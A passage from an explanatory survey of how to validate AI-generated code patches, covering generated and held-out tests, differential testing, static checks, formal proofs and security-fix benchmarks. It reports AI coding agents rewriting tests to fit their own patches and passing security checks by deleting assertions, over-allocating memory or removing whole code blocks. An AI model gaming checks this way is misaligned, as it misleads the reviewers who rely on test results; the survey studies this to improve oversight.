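The first figure is based on two versions of each program. A test can judge both correctly by checking only the input from the bug report, even if it misses every other way of getting the fix wrong. It can also judge both correctly if it requires an accidental detail of the reference patch. The second figure is based on an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task, and a single wrong verdict counts as failure. If a set of tests had a 98% chance of judging each patch correctly, and the verdicts were independent, it would judge all of them correctly only about 7% of the time. So 9.21% does not mean that the tests are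 usually wrong about an individual patch.

The average rates are more useful to a reviewer judging one patch. They approximate r and f, the shares of valid and invalid patches that a reviewer accepts. The last row assumes that half of the incoming patches are valid.

| | GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on buggy program, passes on reference patch | 59.29% | 68.17% | 33.12% |
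| Every verdict right | 9.21% | 7.11% | 5.98% |
| Correct patches accepted (r) | 50.20% | 66.76% | 40.64% |
| Incorrect patches rejected | 88.57% | 85.91% | 80.24% |
| Incorrect patches accepted (f), at most | 11.43% | 14.09% | 19.76% |
| Precision, at least | 81% | 83% | 67% |

The values of f are upper limits because a run that crashes or times out earns no credit either way. GPT-5.6-sol has the highest rejection rate, but its tests reject half of the correct patches. Claude Opus 5 has about the same precision and keeps two-thirds of the correct patches, so it is the better filter here, although it does worse on the stricter score.

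Tests often reject correct patches because they check how a fix is implemented rather than what it does. Lu, Wang and colleagues give an example from the database Redis, where a script could turn a number into scientific notation that another command didn't accept. Two correct patches fix this in different source files. A test that runs a script and reads the stored value would accept both, while a test that looks for a call to a specific helper function would reject at least one.

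They also examine a test that GPT-5.6-sol wrote for Caddy, a web server. Caddy failed to start if its `default_bind` setting listed a second network address. The generated test reproduced the failure and passed with the reference patch, but it differed from the official tests in two ways. It ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. The issue doesn't specify either behaviour, and a maintainer might well decide that the order of the addresses should not matter.

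Some of the disagreements behind the 9.21% therefore come from faulty labels. Lu, Wang and colleagues tried to limit this by excluding tasks whose official tests looked weak or too closely tied to the reference patch. They also excluded tasks whose bug was consistently easy to reproduce, so generated tests would probably do better on ordinary issues.

### Hold some tests back

Even a correct test can lose much of its value if a model keeps revising its patch until the test passes. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, using the 449 tasks of TDD-Bench Verified. A repair system called Agentless wrote a patch for each issue, and e-Otter++ wrote a test from the issue and the old code. Both systems used the same language model, either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. The developers' own hidden tests determined whether each patch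 had resolved its issue.

With Claude, 229 of the first patches passed their generated test, but 50 of those failed the held-out tests. With GPT-4o, 176 passed their generated test, but 58 of those failed the held-out tests.

The researchers then tried to rescue the patches that had not passed. In each round, the model received the test, the functions that the patch changed and the error logs from the old and new code. It decided whether the code or the test was at fault and rewrote that part. A scoring rule gave equal weight to whether the test failed on the old code, whether it passed on the new code, and how much of the changed code it ran. The new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. The loop stopped when the test failed on the old code and passed on the new code, or after 15 rounds.

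| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that pass the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, fail held-out tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Additional passes after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, fail held-out tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| All passes | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, fail held-out tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

The overall shares rise by only three or four points because the loop added few patches, but more than half of those it added were wrong. This may be partly because the loop worked only on issues where the first attempt had failed, which are likely to be harder. The table can't show how much of the error rate this explains. Eight of Claude's 22 new passes resolved their issue, but one of the eight had already been valid and two valid patches elsewhere became invalid, so the net gain was only five.

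In four of the 22 cases, the model had changed either the test alone or both the test and the code. Passing a test that the model has rewritten to suit its patch is very weak evidence that the patch is correct.

One of the study's examples comes from Django's administration pages, which displayed stored JSON data with Python's single quotation marks instead of JSON's double ones. The first patch failed the generated test, which checked only the value `{"foo": "bar"}`. The revised patch passed by converting the value to JSON, and it displayed the empty-field placeholder if the conversion failed. A held-out test used a value that JSON cannot represent and expected Django to show it in Python's notation, but the patch would have hidden it from the user. Neither the issue nor the generated test included such a value, so the author model had to identify the case on its own.

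The researchers also tried hiding the test and telling the model only whether its patch had passed. Claude then produced 18 new passes, of which 13 failed the held-out tests. When they removed the extra hints about the faulty lines as well, it produced 14, of which eight failed. For GPT-4o, 12 of 17 new passes failed with the hints and 11 of 16 failed without them. These numbers are too small to rank the versions, but most of the new passes were wrong in every version.

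Ahmed and colleagues also let the models see the developers' reproduction tests, which a real repair system would not have. Of the 223 Claude patches that passed these tests, 13 failed the regression tests, as did 22 of the 194 from GPT-4o. Good reproduction tests reduced the problem a lot, but the patches still had to be checked for damage to other code.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025 and GPT-4o from 2024. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with the strongest current models, but two studies from autumn 2026 are relevant. *FeatureArc* (2026) follows coding agents as they extend a feature in several stages. The agents finished 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. Across all stages, 50.4% passed the hidden tests, so a pass on the agent's own tests added almost no information.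 When the previous stage had failed, 24.5% of the stages that passed the agent's own tests also passed the hidden ones. Adding features in stages is a different task from fixing one bug, so comparing these rates with the 2025 ones would not show a trend.

Chen and colleagues had models write complete repairs and their own tests for the software-update tasks. They held back one unusual input per task, which a researcher had written from the release note. Of the wrong programs by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, that ran without errors, 51.7% passed the check on ordinary inputs. Adding the held-back input reduced this to 11.4% and caught eight of the nine wrong programs that had passed the model's own tests. For GPT-5.6-luna, the share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%. This stronger model made few mistakes, so the percentages are uncertain, but its mistakes were harder to catch. One held-back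 test per patch may not be enough when a strong model writes the patch.

### When a test stops being independent evidence

A held-out test keeps its value only while it has no influence on the patch. According to Wu and colleagues, the model writing the patch may be influenced by seeing the test itself, a failure message, a record of which lines ran, or repeated pass and fail results. If it uses any of these to revise the patch, the test no longer counts as unseen. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a system in which a separate agent writes the tests and a repair agent receives them as feedback. The tests still shape the final patch, even though a different agent wrote them.

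Repeated attempts make a test less reliable even when the model writing the patches learns nothing from it. Suppose each invalid patch independently has a 10% chance of passing a held-out test. If a system keeps submitting new invalid patches until one passes, the probability that it succeeds within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The probability that at least one passes is the same if the system writes ten invalid patches at once and uses the test to choose among them.

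It is therefore best to run the held-out tests once, on the final patch. If the patch fails, the reviewer has to tell the author model something about the failure, or its next attempt will be a guess. For the quantity box, the reviewer could explain that the shop must show an error for text that isn't a number, and hand over the test. That test can still catch the same mistake, but it is no longer held out, so the next patch needs a new held-out test, such as one that enters `3 boxes` in the quantity box. A record of which tests the author model saw, and when, lets a later reader check which passes were on tests it had not seen.

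Keeping a test secret doesn't make it fully independent. Wu and colleagues note that a hidden test written by the same model as the patch may rest on the same misreading of the report, and that a model may have seen a project's hidden tests in its training data. But a different model is not necessarily a better test writer. On 21 tasks where all four of Chen and colleagues' models had written usable inputs, a model's own inputs missed 16.1% of its wrong repairs on average, while inputs from the other models missed 18.7%. The strongest model's inputs did best or tied for best against every model's mistakes. This is weak evidence that the test writer's skill matters more than whether it is a different model, since there were only four models and few wrong repairs in each comparison.

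## Comparing how the program behaves with and without the patch

*Differential testing* runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares what they do. Unlike an ordinary test, it doesn't require an expected result in advance, so a reviewer can try thousands of inputs and work out the right answer only for those on which the versions disagree.

### The steps of a comparison

The first step is to choose two versions to compare. Before release, these are normally the program with and without the patch, but researchers who study old bugs can also compare a generated patch with the reference patch. The next step is to find inputs that reach the changed code, because the versions behave identically on all others. Each version then runs several times on each input, since some programs depend on the clock or on random numbers and their output varies even when the code doesn't. Only differences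 that persist across runs are worth keeping. Finally, someone has to decide which of these differences are faults.

The web shop's page counter shows why the last step is the hard one. With ten goods to a page, the versions give these page counts:

| Items | Old program | Faulty patch | Reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 25 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

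The faulty patch differs from the old program in every row, always by one page. At 25 items the difference is the fix the customer asked for. At 20 and 30 it is a new bug, and at 0 nobody has said what the shop should do. The reviewer can't tell these cases apart from the outputs alone and needs a statement of what was intended, such as the customer's complaint. If the reviewer compares the faulty patch with the reference patch instead, the difference at 25 items disappears, but the one at 0 remains, and the shop's owner may prefer the faulty patch's output there.

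### Comparing generated patches with the developers' fixes

Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to make this comparison on real projects. They took all 877 plausible patches that three systems (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) had produced for SWE-bench Verified. Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. One of these changed how Django encodes session data so that the existing decoding function couldn't handle it. The test that caught this was in a file the benchmark doesn't run.

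PatchDiff then looks for further differences. It traces the developers' tests to find functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the patched code, and picks up to ten. For each function, GPT-4o-mini is given both patches and the surrounding code, and writes ten test files that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each promising test 20 times on each version. It keeps the test if one version passes all 20 runs and the other fails at least once, so the second version doesn't have to fail every time.

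Tests aimed at the change seem to find more differences in behavior. On 133 of the patches, PatchDiff found differences for 56, while two general-purpose test generators found none. But the general-purpose tools had trouble running, and one produced tests for only 3 of the patches and the other for only 40.

Across all 877 patches, PatchDiff found 260 that behaved differently from the reference patch.

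| | Passed all developer tests | Failed a developer test |
|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff found a difference | 215 | 45 |
| PatchDiff found no difference | 594 | 23 |

PatchDiff missed about a third (23 of 68) of the patches that the developers' tests had shown to be wrong, so the 594 patches in the bottom left corner probably include some invalid ones.

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Eleven of the incorrect patches broke some other behaviour, like the SymPy patch that let imaginary coordinates through. Six fixed only part of the problem, three made an unnecessary change that did harm, and two contained plain coding errors. Of the four correct patches, two differed from the reference patch because the reference included a change unrelated to the issue. The other two differed on test inputs for which the program has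 no defined behaviour.

One of the uncertain patches concerns Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Saving a figure to a file failed because the figure contained a canvas object that Python couldn't store. The generated patch leaves the canvas out of the file, so the loaded figure has none. The reference patch makes the canvas available again after loading. The issue's only request is that the error go away, so it gives no reason to prefer either result.

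### What the sample shows about all 877 patches

At least 79 of the 877 patches (9%) are invalid. Of these, 68 failed the developers' tests and only the inspection revealed the other 11. Any higher figure depends on how typical the 77 inspected patches are. If they represent the 260 well, about 74 of the 260 are invalid. Adding the 23 that only the developers' tests caught gives 97, or 11%, which is Wang and colleagues' estimate. Because the sample is so small, chance could move the estimate by nearly three percentage points either way.

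The uncertain patches matter more than the sampling error. If all of them were invalid, the invalid share would rise from 11% to about 31%. Further testing wouldn't narrow this range much, because the uncertainty is about what the maintainers wanted. Neither figure includes invalid patches among the 594 for which PatchDiff found no difference.

In 21 of the 77 inspected patches, the difference came from something the generated patch did in addition to what the reference patch did. Of these 21, 8 (38%) were incorrect, compared with 14 (25%) of the other 56. The numbers are too small to prove much, but unrequested additions are easy to spot and worth questioning, so a reviewer might look for them first.

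An older study, *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019), reports far fewer doubtful cases. It examined 638 patches that 14 repair tools had written for the Java bugs in Defects4J. Two test generators produced random inputs and recorded what the developers' fixed program did with them. The resulting tests flagged 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled incorrect. They also flagged 16 of the 257 labelled correct, but inspection showed that ten of those labels were wrong, which left six false alarms. Some came from inputs that the function was never meant to accept, and three from flaws or optimisations in the developers' fix.

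The labels explain much of this success. Researchers in this field usually call a patch correct only if it is equivalent to the developers' fix. A valid patch that behaves differently from that fix on some unimportant input would have been labeled incorrect, and flagging it would have counted as a success.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested a current model, Claude Opus 4.8, on all 500 Verified tasks. Its patches passed the hidden tests on 425 of them (85.0%). They then searched for tests that the reference patch passes and the generated patch fails. Only 58.2% of the tasks had a patch that also survived this search, so about 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 32%, behaved differently from the reference patch. This is close to PatchDiff's 30%. Ma and colleagues count all of these patches as flawed, but many of PatchDiff's differences were uncertain on inspection, so it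 seems safer to read the 32% as the share of passing patches that need a human decision.

### Comparing with the old program

A reviewer of a new patch has no reference patch but can always compare the patched program with the old one. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, a tool that compares how code behaves before and after a pull request. A model reads the change and writes up to 40 short usage examples, half of them for corner cases. Testora runs each example on both versions. If both raise an error, it discards the example because the example probably misuses the library.

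A model then judges each remaining difference using the pull request's title, description and discussion. It answers five questions: whether the difference is more than cosmetic, whether randomness could explain it, whether the example uses only public functions, whether its inputs are legal, and whether the new result matches what the developer intended. Testora reports a difference only if all five answers indicate a fault.

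One pull request to SciPy was supposed to make a statistical function accept more types of array, but it also changed the function's result for the same 14 numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Its description didn't call for a different result, and the developers had merged the change without noticing. Testora found 19 such bugs in four Python projects. Pradel reported the 13 that still existed, and developers had confirmed 10 of them by March 2025.

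Most differences are harmless, however. Pradel labelled 164 of them by hand and found that 139 were intended, so a reviewer who rejected a change for every difference would be wrong about 85% of the time. Testora's model caught about 15 of the 25 unintended differences (60%). It also raised about 11 false alarms, so 58% of the differences it reported as unintended were correctly identified.

Pradel tested merged pull requests rather than generated patches. The model that generates a patch often writes its description too, so the bug report is a safer guide than the description to what the patch should do.

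Comparison with the old program also can't expose an incomplete fix. If a patch corrects the reported input but leaves a similar one wrong, both versions give the same wrong result for the similar input. Comparing the patch with another candidate for the same bug can sometimes reveal the missed input. For example, one candidate for the shop's quantity box might return 0 for `l0` while another shows an error. At least one of them may be handling that input badly, and the reviewer can then tell which from the customer's report. If every candidate makes the same mistake, no difference appears.

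### Crashes and execution traces

Some faults can be recognized without knowing what a program is meant to do, because hardly any program should crash or write to memory it doesn't own. Opad, a tool from 2017, generates inputs for the old program and rejects a patch that introduces a new crash or memory error. It can't detect a patch that only makes the program return the wrong number. According to Wu and colleagues, Opad rejected 321 of 427 invalid patches in its original evaluation on C programs.

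Opad did much worse on Java. In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017) adapted it to look for new runtime errors and tried it on 110 invalid patches. It rejected none with up to 20 generated tests per patch, and three with up to 50. Java prevents most memory errors, so there was less for Opad to find. Python does too, so results on Python patches would probably be closer to those on Java.

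Xiong and colleagues proposed a different check, PATCH-SIM, which examines how the program reaches its result. A correct patch should change little about the way a passing test runs and more about the way a failing test runs. PATCH-SIM records the sequence of statements that each test executes before and after the patch. It then finds the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of statements that appears in both records in the same order, and calculates a distance:

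**distance = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer record)**

Suppose a passing test executes statements 1 to 8 before the patch, but only statements 1 and 2 after it because the function returns early. The longest common subsequence of the two runs has two statements, so the distance is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the largest distance for any passing test is at least 0.25, or if it is at least as large as the average distance for the failing tests.

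Comparing the program's behavior with and without a patch can catch a bad patch that passes weak tests. In a Java chart library, drawing a certain kind of empty chart raised an error, and a generated patch made the drawing function return immediately. The tests all passed because they checked only that no error occurred. But a test that drew a chart before the patch now drew nothing, and its trace changed almost completely.

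PATCH-SIM can also use new inputs without knowing the correct output. It treats a new input as a passing test if the old program's trace for it looks most like that of an existing passing test. With these extra inputs, it rejected none of the 29 valid patches and 62 of the 110 invalid ones, compared with 54 invalid ones without them.

Those 29 valid patches came from repair tools, which mostly make small edits. When Xiong and colleagues tested PATCH-SIM on 194 patches by human developers, it rejected 16. In ten of these, the program behaved almost as before but executed different statements, for example because the developer had called another method that does the same job.

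A later reassessment, *Attention* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), was less favourable. It used PraPR, a repair tool that tries every one-line change in a large fixed set, to collect 1,988 plausible patches. Only 83 were correct. PATCH-SIM could process 503 of the 1,988, and it rejected 210 of 493 invalid patches and 3 of 10 valid ones. One of these three valid patches changed `>=` to `>` in a condition that raises an error. Some passing tests that used to trigger the error now continued running without triggering it, so their traces changed a lot.

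Ten valid patches are too few for a reliable rate, but PATCH-SIM also rejected many valid patches in two larger sets. It rejected 51 of 237 valid patches from 21 older tools, or 22%. On developers' patches it rejected 65 of 175, or 37%, compared with 8% in the original study. The two studies used different generated tests, which may account for part of the difference. The rule uses the largest change in any passing test, so each additional test is another chance for a valid patch to exceed the limit.

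Yang and colleagues also tested Opad with two Java test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop. The table includes anti-patterns, a set of fixed rules that the next part explains. The last column, r/f, is the factor by which a check multiplies the odds that a patch is valid.

| Check and patches | Invalid patches rejected | Valid patches rejected | r/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATCH-SIM, Xiong and colleagues | 62 of 110 (56%) | 0 of 29 | 2.3 |
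| PATCH-SIM, 21 older tools | 249 of 641 (39%) | 51 of 237 (22%) | 1.3 |
| PATCH-SIM, PraPR | 210 of 493 (43%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1.2 |
| Opad with EvoSuite, PraPR | 267 of 1,905 (14%) | 2 of 83 (2%) | 1.1 |
| Opad with Randoop, PraPR | 346 of 1,905 (18%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 1.0 |
| Anti-patterns, PraPR | 361 of 1,905 (19%) | 28 of 83 (34%) | 0.8 |

Opad rejected valid and invalid patches at the same rate when it used Randoop. It rejected 21% of developers' patches when using Randoop and 14% when using EvoSuite. In one case, a developer moved a check for bad arguments into a branch that a generated test did not reach. The test deliberately used a bad argument, and the patched program raised a different error from the one the test expected.

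Coding agents often restructure code across several files, so their patches may look more like developers' patches than like PraPR's one-line edits. If so, these checks may reject agents' patches at high rates, as they did developers' patches. Wu and colleagues recommend re-evaluating such checks before anyone relies on them for agents. A later section covers how many bugs get fixed after filtering.

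### Checking the code without running it

Static analysis examines the text of a program without executing it, so it can inspect lines that no test reaches. One patch that Wang and colleagues judged incorrect tries to catch an error type called `SympifyError` but never defines the name. The existing tests didn't reach that line, but an ordinary checker for undefined names would have flagged it in seconds.

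It is much harder to tell from the code alone whether a patch does what the bug report asks. The anti-patterns in the table are rules against kinds of change that often spoil a repair, such as deleting a condition or adding an early exit. They rejected a larger share of PraPR's valid patches than of its invalid ones. For example, the rules forbid one valid fix because it disabled a condition, but none of them covers an invalid patch that used the raw height in place of a call that calculates a margin.

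Other static methods rely on the assumption that a correct patch stays close to the original code. Yang and colleagues show that this assumption is unreliable. Replacing a condition with `false` has the same effect as deleting the block it controls, but the two edits get very different similarity scores. ODS, a classifier trained on 202 features of the code, rejected more than 40% of developers' patches.

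All these measurements concern older repair tools, and no recent study seems to count how many invalid agent patches a static checker catches. Still, running one takes little compute. An undefined name is a good reason to send a patch back, but an unusual-looking edit only justifies a closer read.

### Contracts and formal proof

A written contract states what a function requires of its inputs and what it promises about its result. For the page counter, with at least one item and at least one item per page, it could be:

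**(pages − 1) × per_page < items ≤ pages × per_page**

The right half of the contract means that every item fits on a page, and the left half means that no page is empty. A reviewer can run the patched function on any number of inputs and check each result against the contract without a reference patch. For 20 items, the faulty patch returns 3 pages, which violates the left half because 20 is not less than 20.

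A *formal proof* covers every possible input, while testing against a contract covers only the inputs that someone tries. The number of items equals q × per_page + s, where q is the number of full pages and s is the number of items left over. The faulty patch always returns q + 1. When s is 0, the left half of the contract becomes q × per_page < q × per_page, which is false, so the patch is wrong whenever the last page is full. The reference patch returns q when s is 0 and q + 1 otherwise, which satisfies both halves of the contract in either case.

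Programs called verifiers can check such arguments automatically. *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025) uses one to review generated fixes in Dafny, a language in which programmers write contracts alongside the code. A model proposes a change to a suspicious line, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. The method assumes that the program has one bug and that the contract is correct.

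Contracts are harder to write for ordinary software. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Oracle Labs using JML, a notation for contracts in Java. Adding contracts to the code helped models write better unit tests, especially for edge cases and error handling, but JML could not express enough of what production code needs.

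Ma and colleagues attempted full proofs for real bug reports. For every task in SWE-bench Verified, their agents wrote a formal specification (a contract precise enough for a verifier), a version of the fix in the verifier's language, and a proof. Proving every function that the fix calls would be too much work, so the agents replaced unchanged functions with assumptions about their behaviour and tested those assumptions on many inputs. In one Matplotlib task, a histogram's axis didn't stretch to fit the whole plot. The specification requires the calculated frame to contain every point and touch the outermost one on each side.

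They then measured how often Claude Opus 4.8 resolved the issues with different kinds of help. The figures for help from a verifier are averages over three verifiers.

| Help given to the model | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A verifier, for a specification it writes itself | 84.8% |
| The functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 95.1% |

The agents that wrote the correct specifications had seen the reference patch and the hidden tests, so nobody could write specifications that way while the bug was still open. The 95.1% shows how valuable a complete statement of intent would be, and the 84.8% is closer to what can be achieved with proof today.

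The specifications were the weak point: in a separate exercise, the model wrote them from the issue and the code alone, and only 56% passed an audit by other models. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. For the shop's quantity box, a specification might require only that the shop not charge for text that isn't a number. The faulty patch that returns 0 meets this requirement, and a verifier would accept the proof, but the customer would still see no error message.

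The audit may also help reviewers select patches. When the model wrote both a specification and a patch, the specification passed the audit for about 50% of the patches that resolved their issue and 8% of those that didn't. Accepting only patches whose specification passes the audit would raise the odds that a patch is valid about sixfold, but it would also reject about half the valid patches. This assumes that the audit works as well on open bugs and that the hidden tests correctly identify valid patches.

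The program that the verifier checks is also separate from the patch that users receive, because the two are in different languages or files. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an agent submits both a proved program and a patch for the repository. The verifier checks only the proved program, and the benchmark's tests check the patch. In the more successful of two training set-ups, 88.1% of the agent's attempts were fully verified, but only 72.5% resolved the issue. At least 15.6% of the attempts therefore had an accepted proof but a patch that failed the tests.

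## Checking a security fix

A security flaw is a bug that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private files or take over a server. A report of the flaw often includes a *proof-of-concept input* (PoC) that triggers it. A reviewer can use the PoC as a reproduction test by running it on the patched program to see whether the attack still succeeds. But an attacker can try any other input, so a valid fix also has to stop attacks that nobody has reported yet.

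### Why one blocked attack is weak evidence

Suppose the web shop lets customers download an invoice by typing its file name, which the shop adds to the path of its `invoices` folder. A researcher types `../settings.txt`, where `../` means "go up one folder", and receives the shop's private settings. An author model patches the shop to refuse any name that begins with `../`. The researcher's PoC now fails, but `2026/../../settings.txt` still works, because it goes down into a folder for 2026 and then up twice. A valid fix would work out which file the whole path leads to and refuse any file outside the `invoices` folder.

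*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. Mruby's compiler turns a script into simple instructions, which a virtual machine runs. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into one array. Because of a wrong number in the code, it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it should not have accessed.

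The developers corrected the compiler, but a coding agent instead added a check to the virtual machine where the program had crashed. This stopped the proof-of-concept exploit, which assigned to part of a string, but assigning to part of an array in a similar way still triggered the flaw. The check also did nothing if the first argument was an array. The program then silently used that array as the whole list of arguments and computed a wrong answer.

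Agents often patch the place where the program crashed. A crash report lists the functions that were running at that moment, so they are an obvious place to start. Shen and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, on SEC-bench, an older benchmark that checks only the PoC, and it passed 97.3% of the tasks. In 92 tasks, the developers' fix lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, but 64% of the agent's patches for these tasks changed a listed function and still passed.

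People also write faulty security fixes. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, a 2026 study of repeated security fixes, describes a flaw (CVE-2018-7191) whose first patch added a check on a device's name. The check was faulty and created a new vulnerability, which a later patch had to fix.

Attackers can also read a published patch and look for a way around it. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system that keeps attacking its own patches. In 41% of runs, it produced a patch that blocked the first proof-of-concept exploit and then found another input that exploited the same flaw. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports that an attacking agent won 115 of the 117 rounds in which a defending agent changed the code. Many of these rounds came from the same continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials of a patch.

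### The PHP range() case

A patch can also stop every crash and still be wrong. PHP's `range(start, end)` returns a list of values, which are numbers if either argument is a number. So `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 in steps of 1 and return ten numbers, ending with 0.9, but it crashed.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traces the crash to a shortcut in the code. The function gives each argument a type code: 5 for a number with a decimal point, 6 for an ordinary string, and 7 for a string that contains a single digit. (PHP normally uses 7 for arrays.) The codes for two ordinary strings add up to 12, so the function treated both arguments as text whenever their codes added up to 12 or more. For 9.9 and `'0'` the sum is 5 + 7 = 12, so PHP tried to read the number 9.9 as text and crashed.

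The developers replaced the sum with a separate check of each argument. In simplified form:

```diff
-if (start_type + end_type < 12)
+if (start_type < 6 || end_type < 6)
     treat the arguments as numbers
```

A generated patch left the faulty sum in place. It added a check further down, just before the function reads the text, that raises an error if either argument isn't a string.

| | Developers' fix | Generated patch |
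|---|---|---|
| PHP's existing tests | pass | pass |
| PoC no longer crashes PHP | yes | yes |
| Result of `range(9.9, '0')` | ten numbers, from 9.9 to 0.9 | error: the first argument must be a string |

The developers' fix came with a test that runs the same call and compares the result with the ten expected numbers. The generated patch fails this test. PHP's documentation allows a mixture of numbers and strings, so a reviewer could have written the test before seeing any patch.

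### Tests that came with the developers' fixes

Yu, Shi and colleagues built PVBench, a collection of 209 flaws with tests of this kind from 20 C and C++ projects. They ran three repair tools on it, each with two models from spring 2025 (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4), and gave each combination five attempts per flaw. Of the resulting patches, 2,952 stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests, but 1,250 of these (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests. The failure rate was between 32% and 50% for every combination of tool and model.

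The researchers then compared each of the 1,702 remaining patches with the developers' fix.

| Patches that passed the new tests | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the developers' fix | 1,266 | 74.4% |
| Correct, but harder to see why | 208 | 12.2% |
| Correct, but with slower or more memory-hungry code | 56 | 3.3% |
| Got round a safety check | 172 | 10.1% |

Patches in the last row deleted an assertion, for example, or reserved far more memory than needed so that a wrong index no longer ran past the end. Yu, Shi and colleagues consider these patches incorrect. Without them, 1,530 of the 2,952 patches were valid, so the PoC and the existing tests had a precision of about 52%.

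The true precision may be somewhat higher, because some of the 1,250 failures are debatable. Many of the new tests require an exact error message or error type, which a valid fix need not reproduce. The researchers attributed 680 of the failures to broken specifications, as in the PHP case, 55 to poor coding, and 515 to a wrong root cause, which they define as changing a different function from the one the developers changed.

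One of those 515 involves a Python object that needs a list of its fields. If a script deleted the list and then created the object, Python crashed. The developers changed the code that creates the object to require the list, while the generated patch made a general-purpose function return an error when it received nothing. With either patch, Python reports an error for the PoC. The developers' fix is clearly better because it prevents the invalid object from being created, but a user who only ran the PoC might not care about the difference.

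The failures were also concentrated in certain flaws. For 28% of the flaws, every patch that passed the first round of tests failed the second, and for 31%, every patch that passed the first also passed the second. Trying again with another of these tools would often have produced another plausible but wrong patch.

### More crashing inputs, then harmless ones

PVBench's extra tests check only one or a few inputs per flaw. PatchBench, a benchmark Shen and colleagues built in 2026, checks many more. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, and each patch goes through two stages.

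The first stage looks for other ways to trigger the same flaw by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. One fuzzer starts from the PoC, follows the same path through the program and then branches off. A second explores the program more widely. Each runs for ten minutes on the vulnerable program, with a *sanitizer* that reports illegal uses of memory. The researchers keep the inputs that crash the vulnerable program but not the program with the reference patch. The first fuzzer found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, and the second found 4. A generated patch fails if any of these inputs still causes a sanitizer error.

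The second stage uses inputs that cause no error in either the vulnerable program or the correctly patched one. On these inputs, the program with the generated patch must run without a memory error and produce the same output as it does with the reference patch. It must also pass every unit test that it passes with the reference patch.

| Agent and model | Stops the PoC | Stops every crashing input | Passes both stages |
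|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

The first three rows show the three best of the 11 agents. If a reviewer accepted every Codex patch that stopped the PoC, about 61% of the accepted patches would pass both stages. Requiring patches to stop the other crashing inputs too would raise this to about 72%. PoC results are also a poor guide to which agent is better. OpenHands with GPT-5 stops far more PoCs than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solves slightly fewer tasks.

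Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the PoC but failed a later check. Of these, 41 added a check near the crash that didn't cover other routes to the same flaw. Another agent's failed patch for nDPI, which analyses network traffic, avoided an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

Without the output comparison, the agents' scores would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average. The researchers read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that none had properly fixed the flaw. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed both stages still left part of the cause in place.

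These tasks are harder than average because Shen and colleagues chose only flaws whose fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. An agent would probably do better on a random sample of memory flaws.

A reviewer of a new patch can run most of the first stage, but the second stage requires a reference patch. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program's outputs with those of the vulnerable program instead, although even a correct fix may change some of them.

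### Patches a model may have remembered

Most benchmarks use old flaws whose fixes are public, so a model may have seen the fix in training. To estimate how often this matters, Shen and colleagues scored how closely each patch generated for SEC-bench resembled the developers' patch. The score ignores comments and message wording but takes the surrounding code into account. They treated patches scoring above 0.75 as probably memorised.

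By this measure, about 25% of the agents' patches were memorised: 22.0% for Codex, 24.3% for OpenHands and 27.7% for Claude Code. When the same models received only the code around the flaw and had no tools, the average was 11%.

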